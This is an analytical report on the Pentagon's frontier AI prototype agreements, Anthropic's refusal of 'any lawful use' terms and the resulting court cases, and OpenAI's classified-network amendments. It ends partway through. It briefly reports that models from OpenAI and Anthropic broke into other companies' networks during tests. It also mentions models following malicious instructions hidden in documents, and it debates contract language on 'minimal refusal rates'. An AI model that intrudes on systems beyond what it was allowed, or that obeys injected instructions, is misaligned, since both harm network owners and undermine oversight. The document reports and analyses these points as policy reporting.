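This exchange makes practical sense. A developer that has never seen a military logistics problem cannot easily build or test a model for one, and a realistic test dataset may do more for safety than a general promise to be careful. Officials also need to know what the next generation of models will be able to do before they write a five-year budget.

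But the exchange also lets a vendor comment on the strategy that will determine how much DoD buys from it. Under a standard contract, the FAR's rules on organizational conflicts of interest can stop a company from helping to shape a purchase and then competing for it. An OT includes such a limit only if the parties write one in. Warren's letter raised a related worry about xAI. She saw no sign that its agreement limited how Musk could use data about national security or his competitors. Access to DoD's plans could give all four companies an advantage over any developer without an agreement.

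Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge who studies AI and military conflict, told The Intercept that the documents appear to be the first to detail the extent of this collaboration. She described engineers working "in lockstep" with DoD on surveillance, targeting and killing. The agreements cover combat and intelligence, but the language The Intercept quotes is too general to show which of the activities she named the first prototypes supported. For example, "autonomous systems" could mean an armed drone, an unarmed one or a program that defends a network.

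### Completion and follow-on production

Both sides expected the prototypes to lead to something larger. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for 'frontier AI' projects* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying in June 2025 that the project was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement" and that the uses were "yet to be determined".

This suggests that the OpenAI agreement contains the follow-on provision that the REAN Cloud prototype lacked. The other legal condition is successful completion, but neither DoD's notices nor The Intercept's reporting gives the success criteria for any of the four agreements. The public therefore cannot tell how well a model must perform before its developer qualifies for production.

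The mix of tasks makes those criteria especially important. A company completes a seminar or briefing by giving it, regardless of how well its model works. Suppose eight of an agreement's ten deliverables are briefings, exercises and written forecasts. If the other two require only a working prototype, the company could complete the whole project without meeting any accuracy standard.

Later versions of the agreements added deliverables. Under GAO's reasoning in the Oracle case, a company might have to finish those too before it could receive a production award.

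DoD could in principle make separate production awards to several of the companies. With four prototype agreements, it can compare the models on the same military tasks and drop one that fails, an option the Army lacked with its first combat headset. But officials would have little to compare if the companies worked on unrelated problems instead of running a common set of tests.

### Limits on use in the original deals

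OpenAI made the first public statement about limits, saying that every use under its agreement had to be consistent with its usage policies. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that these policies "prohibit its use for the development or use of weapons". Anthropic later sued the government and wrote in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that DoD had once agreed to its bans on autonomous lethal warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

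OpenAI's rule was in tension with the CDAO's stated interests. In 2024 the office had published a list of "warfighting" uses for its new AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, including uncrewed systems and the development and testing of weapons. The 2025 notice used the same broad term and excluded nothing. OpenAI and DoD could both sign because the agreement left specific uses to be decided later, but this also postponed any argument over when support for combat becomes use of a weapon.

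Developers can also change their usage policies. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until early 2024, when the company removed those words. If an agreement refers only to a developer's current policy, the developer can loosen or tighten the limits on use without signing a contract modification. Both sides would have more certainty if the agreement specified a dated version of the policy and required their consent to any change.

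### What officials would say about testing

Soon after the July awards, DefenseScoop asked the CDAO what it had done to establish that the four models could be trusted for military work. A defense official replied by email that DoD "will assess both the opportunities and risks" during the prototyping effort and was using "risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle". The official did not describe any test completed before the awards and declined to elaborate.

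Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, thought this was a poor answer to an easy question and called its vague wording "a missed opportunity". He had been the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, one of the offices DoD merged to create the CDAO. He said that in that job he had kept sensitive details from reporters but still felt he owed the public an account of testing. He told DefenseScoop that the official should simply have said that the CDAO would work closely with the companies on testing and on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail.

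Shanahan did not object to experiments, but he worried that officials might use the same models for intelligence assessments or operational plans, where a confident error could have serious consequences. Before any such use, he wanted the companies to share their internal test results and the government to be able to run its own tests. He also wanted to know whether DoD had received the models' weights, the numerical values set during training. With the weights, government evaluators could examine a model in ways that ordinary access does not allow.

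An Anthropic official told DefenseScoop, "we do not share our model weights." The official cited the company's "rigorous safety testing", favorable results on public leaderboards, and certification under ISO/IEC 42001. That international standard covers how an organization manages its AI work, so certification does not show how well Claude performs a particular military task. The other three companies did not respond.

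The CDAO's reply is partly defensible, because nobody can test a model for a use that hasn't been chosen, and these agreements existed partly to find uses. Officials could still have run general checks before signing, such as measuring how easily each model leaks data or follows malicious instructions hidden in a document. They could also have disclosed whether the agreements required tests before a prototype reached operational users.

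Little of this is clear from the pages released in 2026. The Intercept reports duties to give briefings on model performance and to forecast risks, but describes no clause in the original agreements on audits, incident reports or a minimum test score. Because DoD blacked out so much, this is weak evidence that no such clauses exist. DoD withheld the descriptions of the added deliverables, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

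OpenAI's February 2026 amendment for classified networks has one section on "System Oversight" and another on testing and refining its models. DoD redacted the text of both sections but left the headings visible, according to The Intercept's coverage, including *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). None of the Google or xAI documents released by then had an oversight section, but DoD had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

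DoD could reveal more about the agreements without exposing military secrets. An adversary would learn almost nothing about a mission from knowing whether a company must report a serious failure within 24 hours or 30 days, or whether the government may run its own tests.

### Should developers forecast their own risks?

All four agreements schedule "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict what could go wrong with AI models, including their own. The agreements' rationale is that frontier developers have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and know what is coming next. They can warn DoD about the risks of upcoming models so that it can prepare and avoid "strategic surprise".

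The argument has some merit. A developer knows what data it used in training, which internal tests a model failed, and what its unreleased models can do. An outside evaluator with ordinary access may need months to find a weakness that the developer's engineers already know about, and cannot test a model the developer has not yet shown to anyone.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, opposes giving developers this role. She told The Intercept that developers have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and have favored risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. Warning about an arms race can also help a company sell to the military. She considers self-reporting a conflict of interest, and a "subversion of democratic processes" when it lets companies decide questions of life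 and death.

She also cited recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. In her view, these incidents cast doubt on whether the developers are fit to help build safeguards at all. The incidents are evidence against relying on a developer's controls alone. But they also support part of the rationale for the contracts, because the companies had information that others lacked, and the public learned of the incidents from them.

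Khlaaf had made a related argument in 2025, when DoD announced the agreements. She told DefenseScoop that independent assessment has long been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems, and that it usually takes far longer than the CDAO had spent on these awards. She acknowledged that some research and experimental contracts might not need it, but she thought these did because DoD had said that the models would address "critical national security challenges". DoD had also recently halved the office that oversees operational testing.

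Her example was Grok, which praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" shortly before xAI received its agreement. She attributed this to xAI's change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. A developer can make such a change in minutes. An independent test of the earlier version would not have caught the new behavior, which is another reason to repeat tests after each update.

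The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. The contracts' rationale concerns forecasts about future models, for which the developer is often the only source. Khlaaf's objection is most persuasive when officials must decide whether a finished model is safe enough for a given job, because the developer gains directly from a favorable answer. The language The Intercept quotes does not make a company's forecast a substitute for DoD's own tests, but DoD could still end up using it as one if the forecast arrives on time and the tests are delayed.

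DoD can compare the four companies' forecasts, which should expose a company that leaves out a risk its competitors consider obvious. But comparison won't correct a bias that all four share, and all four benefit if DoD concludes that it must adopt AI faster. To correct a shared bias, officials need evaluators who do not sell frontier models. The CDAO's open call in May 2025 asked for tools suited to this work, including benchmarks, test harnesses, monitoring software and methods for assessing risk.

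Buying those tools would help only if the agreements also gave evaluators the right to use them. An agreements officer could require each developer to share the test results behind its forecasts and let government or outside testers try to reproduce them. DoD would still draw on the developer's knowledge but could check its claims.

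## Anthropic's limits on military use and the Pentagon's response

When Anthropic signed its $200 million agreement in July 2025, its usage policy for military customers contained two firm limits. That fall, DoD asked the company to drop them. Anthropic refused, DoD declared it a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic sued. The lawsuit forced the government to file its internal memos and the negotiators' emails, so the public knows more about these limits than about almost anything else in the four frontier agreements. The fullest account is an August 27, 2026 order by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who ruled mostly in Anthropic's favor.

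### What the limits covered

Anthropic's policy prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare." It allowed many other uses, including foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

The order defines neither phrase. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether the policy bans a drone from picking its targets from a list that an officer approved an hour earlier, or analysts from buying phone-location data on 50,000 people to find one suspect.

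As with Claude inside Maven, the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how officials used the model, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The model stayed the same until DoD replaced it with a new one that DoD and outside cloud companies had tested.

Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for DoD, said that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a partner software vendor, questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told DoD that the company had no objection. Michael still cited the incident as evidence of a hostile attitude. A company that can't monitor its model has few ways other than asking to check whether a contractual limit is being followed, and this episode may discourage AI companies from asking.

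DoD had not previously treated the limits as a security problem. While the limits were in force, DoD gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and approved Claude for sensitive unclassified work.

### From a draft clause to a deadline

The dispute began over a new purchase in fall 2025, when Anthropic and DoD discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a DoD platform for AI tools. DoD made its "all lawful uses" clause a condition of the deal. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

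Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic worried, too, that Claude could collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei offered more than once to help DoD move to another supplier.

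The hardest point for DoD seems to have been how to handle exceptions. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 4 meeting that DoD could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the bans. They were offering flexibility, but Michael described the offer as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain." The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond the usage policy itself. Still, a commander would understandably not want a mission to depend on reaching a vendor by phone.

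On January 9, 2026, Secretary Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every DoD contract for AI services. In the section on the subject, he promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism." Hegseth imposed the requirement directly rather than by changing the DFARS. The sentence the court quotes from the memo refers to a "contract" and does not mention OTs, but an agreements officer would be unwise to treat that omission as an exemption for OTs.

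The memo also removed much of the freedom that an OT is supposed to offer. An officer could no longer accept a limit on use in exchange for, say, better access to the developer's test results. Hegseth prescribed this term ten months after telling DoD's components not to add restrictive policies of their own to his OT directive.

Both sides argued their case publicly. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he then gave an interview to the New York Times. Hegseth said DoD would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars."

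They met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, DoD would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which the government can require companies to fill national defense orders. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because together they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

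Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as DoD six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation on social media and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity with Anthropic."

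### The designation under section 3252

Congress passed what is now section 3252 of title 10 after concluding in 2010 that a global technology industry left DoD's networks open to attack. The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for command of military forces. It defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it.

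The secretary must first consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which other measures he considered. DoD's own rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

DoD prepared most of this paperwork after Hegseth's announcement. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on Monday, March 2, one business day later, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. In the memo, Michael called Anthropic's terms an attempt to gain an "operational veto" and warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation.

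On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

On March 5, DoD's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all of the department's systems within 180 days, or by about September 1. The Treasury, the State Department and other civilian agencies cut off Claude within days. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions. The company estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if those actions stood.

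### The August ruling

Judge Lin suspended the government's actions with a preliminary injunction on March 26, about two weeks after Anthropic sued. In August she granted the company summary judgment on most of its claims, deciding them without a trial on facts that neither side genuinely disputed.

The judge found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had quietly refused the clause. But the limits had been in place for two years, and nobody at DoD had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. The government also told the court that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. By that reasoning, Anthropic could not have removed the risk by accepting DoD's terms.

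The government had also violated the company's Fifth Amendment right to due process by giving it no chance to respond first. The judge thought a hearing would have made a difference because DoD had misunderstood the technology. In a March 17 declaration, Michael said that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. He dropped that claim in his next declaration, a week later, and the government then argued that Anthropic might deliberately corrupt future versions. By August it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

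The designation also failed under section 3252. Judge Lin read the statute as aimed at covert sabotage and found that it did not cover a supplier's open refusal of a contract term. Hegseth had only asserted that no less intrusive measure would work, and his letters to Congress did not discuss any. The risk assessment had come from Michael, the official negotiating with the company, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all commerce between Anthropic and military contractors.

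Anthropic won only part of the case. The judge rejected its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled in favor of several agencies that had taken only interim steps or no steps at all.

The judge also wrote that DoD is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice," and her order does not stop the government from lawfully ending its agreements with Anthropic. A developer therefore has no right to have its usage policy included in a defense contract. DoD can insist on "any lawful use" and buy from another company, but under this ruling it cannot punish Anthropic for disputing that term.

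### The second designation and the appeals court

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a different law, section 4713 of title 41, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) explains. That section comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

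That court was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how DoD obtains AI during a war. But it acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", the law firm Jones Walker notes. It asked the parties to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

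At the hearing on May 19, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model might still be unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice.

The court ruled for DoD on September 25, with Katsas and Rao in the majority and Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote that DoD had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 law (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). According to the opinion, Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under that law or the Constitution (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department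 of War*).

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk, in the statute's words | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, August 27 | Upheld 2–1, September 25 |
| Further review | The government appealed the March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

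The different wording of the two statutes explains part of the split. A court can more easily uphold a designation under section 4713 because DoD doesn't have to show that the company is an adversary. But the statutes can't explain why one court found constitutional violations in much the same events that the other court considered lawful.

In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20.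 Morse predicted that day that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### Where the dispute stood in December 2026

Anthropic's two court cases had split results. Under the 2018 law, DoD can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the department. The California ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies from the president's order. It also protects Anthropic's business with defense contractors from Hegseth's order, as long as that business is unrelated to their DoD work.

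Contractors may find that distinction hard to apply, especially if their engineers use Claude on both military and civilian products. Attorneys at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A trade association that had supported Anthropic in court warned that the September decision allows more kinds of conduct to count as a supply chain risk (CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)).

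The government's move away from Anthropic was inconsistent. DoD ordered the removal of Claude in March 2026. In April, news reports cited by Judge Lin indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of DoD, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities. White House officials were discussing further work on Mythos with Amodei around the same time.

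Accounts also differ on whether DoD canceled its existing agreements with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that it did, but in the California case the government argued that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. The government's filing is probably the better evidence, at least for the period before the August ruling.

### Who should decide how the military uses a model?

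DoD's strongest argument is about accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws on surveillance and the use of force, and commanders answer to both, but Amodei does not answer to the public in that way. Missile manufacturers do not choose targets, and if elected officials decide that an autonomous weapon is both lawful and necessary, it is not obvious why a supplier's private judgment should stop them.

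Private limits also create practical problems. An officer using a platform with four models might have to follow four differently worded policies. If the company decides what unclear wording means, it has something close to the veto Hegseth complained of, even if it never intends to use it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty such limits create for military operations. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief supporting DoD. In its own brief, quoted by Law&Crime, the government similarly argued that judges should defer most to officials' expertise in predicting threats to national security.

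An "any lawful use" clause also doesn't require anyone to put Claude in a weapon. It leaves that decision to DoD, which can test the model and conclude that it isn't good enough.

Anthropic's case depends partly on what its engineers have learned from seeing how a model fails in training and testing. Amodei told DoD that the limits came from this knowledge, not from "second-guessing" its operational expertise. Equipment makers routinely set operating limits, such as a helicopter's maximum load, and nobody regards these as interference with the chain of command. DoD could reply that a commander can exceed the maximum load in an emergency and take responsibility for it, but a contractual ban allows no such exception.

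The comparison fits autonomous warfare better than surveillance. Whether Claude can tell a soldier from a civilian reliably enough is a factual question, and the answer may change with the next model. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was partly factual too, but it mainly argued that the law had not kept up with the technology. Anthropic may well be right, but an AI developer has no special authority on what the law should permit. Anthropic's better argument is that any company may decline to sell a product for a purpose it finds wrong.

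"Lawful" is also a less certain standard than it sounds, because executive branch lawyers often decide what it means, sometimes in secret, and courts may never review their conclusions. A contractual limit adds an outside check where Congress and the courts may see the least, but the check is weak if the company cannot see how officials use the model.

How much the limits constrain DoD depends on its alternatives. Hegseth said there were many other vendors. If so, Anthropic could refuse to supply its model for a military operation but could not veto the operation, and DoD would bear the cost of switching. The government's objection is much stronger if a single model is so deeply built into classified systems that replacing it would take a year. That risk is a good reason for DoD to avoid depending on one supplier, whatever it thinks of usage policies.

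The judges' remarks about black boxes support both sides' arguments. If a model's behavior is unpredictable, DoD has reason to worry about what a supplier might have put into it. But the same unpredictability supports Anthropic's view that the model shouldn't select and kill people without human control. The government conceded in California that this unpredictability also applies to models from Anthropic's competitors.

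Elected government has a better claim than the developer to set general military policy, but the developer's evidence deserves a great deal of weight in judging whether a particular model works. A contract can separate the two questions. The parties could have agreed to suspend autonomous lethal use until Claude met a stated error rate in DoD's own tests, with Anthropic allowed to see the results. For surveillance, they could have listed the legal authorities under which analysts might use the model and required an amendment to add another. Commanders would then know the rules before an operation and would not have to call the company during it.

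### What a standard contract would have changed

Because Anthropic's agreement with the CDAO was an OT, it did not automatically include the termination and disputes clauses of a standard contract.

The government can end a standard contract for its own convenience without accusing the contractor of anything. For a commercial product, it pays for the work done and reasonable costs resulting from the termination. The bill here would probably have been small because DoD had initially committed little money to the agreement. Officials could have written a short notice and accepted Amodei's offer to help with the transition, without harming the company's reputation.

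DoD may have had much the same option under the OT. Judge Lin noted that it could use its normal procurement authority to remove Claude. *D.C. Circuit Review*, a summary of the court's work on the legal blog Notice & Comment, also contrasted the designation with simply winding down the relationship. The government answered that ending its own agreement would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. The judge replied that Michael's memo had not raised this concern and that the ordinary rules for excluding contractors also restrict subcontracts.

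The government's answer is partly persuasive, though, because most military users reached Claude through other companies' platforms. The subcontracting rule that the judge cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products and subcontracts of $45,000 or less. To remove Claude everywhere by ordinary means, officials might have had to negotiate with one prime contractor after another. That would have been slow, but DoD had given itself 180 days for the removal.

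A standard disputes clause would have changed more. Under the Contract Disputes Act, a contractor can ask the contracting officer for a formal interpretation of a contract term, then appeal to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. If the usage policy were part of the contract, a neutral judge, rather than DoD or Anthropic, could have made the final decision in unclear cases, such as whether a certain use of purchased location data was "mass surveillance".

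Meanwhile, the contractor generally has to keep performing. That duty would have given DoD some legal protection against the sudden loss of service that Michael feared. An OT for a model in operational use should probably include the same duty.

Anthropic could not have used this procedure itself when Claude was supplied as part of another company's platform. A subcontractor normally cannot bring a claim directly against the government and needs the prime contractor to bring one on its behalf. A platform company that wants more orders from DoD may not be eager to do that.

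The disputes process also covers only signed contracts. DoD and Anthropic were mainly arguing about the terms of their next one, and no board can order either side to accept a clause. Hegseth's January memo applied to standard contracts as well, so the negotiations would probably have reached the same deadlock under the FAR. A standard contract would not have protected Anthropic from a designation either, because both supply chain laws let the secretary exclude a company regardless of the terms of its existing contract.

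## OpenAI's amendment and the agreements for classified networks

OpenAI accepted the kind of clause that Anthropic had refused, and did so without a new contract. On February 27, 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, OpenAI and DoD modified the $200 million prototype OT they had signed the previous June. The change allowed the use of OpenAI's models on the military's classified networks.

A modification like this requires signatures from the company and the agreements officer. Section 4022 does not require a new finding from a senior official when the parties change where a model runs or what the military may do with it, as long as the expected cost stays in the same bracket. DoD's daily contract notices cover only actions worth at least $7.5 million, so they omit a modification that adds little or no money. The award record, as copied in HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*,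 still has its 2025 description, which does not mention classified networks.

The work must remain a prototype project. A first trial on a secret network easily qualifies as a pilot under the statute's definition. A service that several commands rely on every day fits that definition less well, though no court or GAO decision has settled where a pilot ends. If DoD can already use the model in operations under the prototype agreement, it also has less need to hurry toward a production award, which carries a performance condition.

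### P00003 and "minimal refusal rates"

On February 6, three weeks before the classified deal, OpenAI and DoD signed a document recording the company's agreement to modification P00003. The Intercept obtained the document and a text of P00003 through its information lawsuit. The text required OpenAI to deliver "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for national security problems. It defined Mission Models as those "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates".

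Models usually refuse requests because their developers have trained them to treat the subject as dangerous. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, would not help rank targets for drone strikes. The military has reason to want fewer refusals, since a model that won't discuss explosives can't help a bomb disposal unit with its work. But the definition does not set a maximum rate or distinguish mistaken refusals from justified ones. Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards".

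The text is a poor contract term because it could support either her reading or a milder one. An evaluator could not tell whether a model that declined 2 percent of requests had met it. A clearer clause would list the tasks the model must perform, set a maximum refusal rate for them, and name the requests it must still decline. A section on testing, as written, would have made refusals a defect for OpenAI to reduce.

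OpenAI and DoD deny that the phrase is in their agreement. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the text appeared to be an early draft from DoD, that OpenAI rejected the language, and that DoD agreed to remove it. DoD spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

The Intercept had asked only for executed documents, and none of the pages it received had a draft marking. The Justice Department attorney handling the lawsuit first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the attorney withdrew the confirmation and said DoD needed more time to investigate. Days after that, the attorney said the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct one but gave no date. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to Under Secretary Michael, had also promised a full explanation, but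 he stopped answering The Intercept's questions. No corrected version appears to have been released by early December 2026.

The denials are plausible. Officials sometimes file a draft in the wrong place, and the signed document of February 6 does not prove which text the parties had in front of them. But OpenAI says DoD asked for the language, and Bliss's statement would be accurate even if a later modification had replaced a signed P00003.

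The February 27 modification has a section with the same heading, which includes the term "Mission Models", but DoD blacked out everything under it. It is therefore unclear whether the parties kept the old definition, replaced it or left the term undefined, which DoD could clarify by releasing one sentence.

### Engineers in the field and a redacted oversight section

The February 27 modification is probably P00004, the next number in the sequence. Under it, OpenAI places engineers with the military to help government employees set up and use its system. The Intercept reports that the engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region such as the Middle East.

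OpenAI presents its on-site staff and its safety researchers with security clearances as a safeguard. These employees may well see more than Anthropic could. But an engineer sent to make a system work for a command is in a poor position to report that command for misusing it. Secrecy rules would also stop the engineer from describing a classified operation to colleagues without clearances, who might include the executives deciding whether to object.

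The "System Oversight" section may require these engineers to report misuse, but DoD withheld its entire text. The heading could refer to OpenAI's monitoring of the military, the military's checks on OpenAI's model, or both.

### "All lawful purposes"

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted on February 28, quotes parts of the contract and describes other protections in the company's own words. OpenAI claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It listed three "red lines," which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system. The quoted contract language is narrower than these red lines.

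The first sentence lets DoD use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". It adds no definite limit beyond existing law, because DoD sets its own operational requirements and the sentence does not identify the protocols.

The sentence may also have removed a limit. In 2025, OpenAI said that every use under the agreement had to comply with its usage policies. The published 2026 language does not mention those policies, and it gives DoD the permission that Hegseth demanded in his January memorandum. If OpenAI and DoD disagreed about whether a use was lawful, DoD's lawyers would decide first. Their decision would probably stand unless OpenAI was willing to sue a major customer.

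### Autonomous weapons

The next clause forbids DoD from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever law, regulation or DoD policy "requires human control", so it applies only where another rule already requires that control. Warren (2026) pointed out to Hegseth in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* that no statute bans lethal autonomous weapons. The main policy is DoD Directive 3000.09, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". DoD decides what level is appropriate, so if it concluded that a certain weapon could properly fire without human control, the clause would not stop OpenAI's model from directing that weapon.

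The ban on other high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that existing authorities already reserve for a human. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) noted that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise of "human responsibility for the use of force" stayed close to DoD policy and stopped short of Anthropic's ban.

A third sentence requires rigorous testing in realistic conditions before DoD deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. This restates the directive, but as a contract term it gives OpenAI grounds to object if DoD skips the tests. It does not entitle OpenAI, or anyone else outside DoD, to see the results.

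OpenAI also says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so that later changes cannot loosen the limits. That would strengthen the limits, because a defense secretary can rewrite a directive without asking Congress. The quoted language only partly supports the claim. The testing sentence cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, but the clause on directing weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. Unless an unpublished clause fixes the date, DoD could reasonably argue that this means whatever policy is in force when it uses the model.

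### Surveillance and the March 2 addition

The original surveillance language mostly lists rules that already bound DoD, including the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and an executive order on intelligence activities. The contract also prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with those authorities, and allows use for domestic law enforcement only where the law permits it.

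The obvious gap was commercial data. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that the government can lawfully buy Americans' information from data brokers, and that using AI to analyze enough of it may amount to mass surveillance. DoD's Defense Intelligence Agency has bought phone location records without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security chief, was therefore wrong when she wrote on X that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to collect or analyze commercial data at scale.

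After several days of criticism, OpenAI and DoD added two sentences to their agreement on March 2. The first forbids using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. The second records DoD's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through personal information DoD has bought. This is the only published clause on use that clearly forbids something existing law allows DoD to do.

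Critics doubted that it would forbid very much. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card". Intelligence agencies already treat information on Americans as "incidental" if they collect it while pursuing foreigners. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that DoD would count compiling dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases as "surveillance" at all. (Carson co-founded a political group that gets part of its funding from Anthropic.)

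Some qualifier is hard to avoid, though. Without one, an analyst who asked the model to summarize a foreign official's emails could breach the contract whenever an American appeared in them. The parties could have kept the word "intentionally" for cases like this and written a separate rule for bulk data, such as requiring a named official to approve each purchased dataset before anyone runs the model on it.

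Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the parties had not yet signed the new language. OpenAI's page presents that language as part of the agreement but gives no signing date.

Altman also announced that DoD's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without "a follow-on modification" to the contract. On its page, OpenAI instead says this would take "a new agreement". A modification would be much easier to arrange, as events in February had just shown. Neither version appears in the contract language that OpenAI quoted. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept that a real exclusion would be in the contract, not in a tweet.

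### Cloud-only deployment and the safety stack

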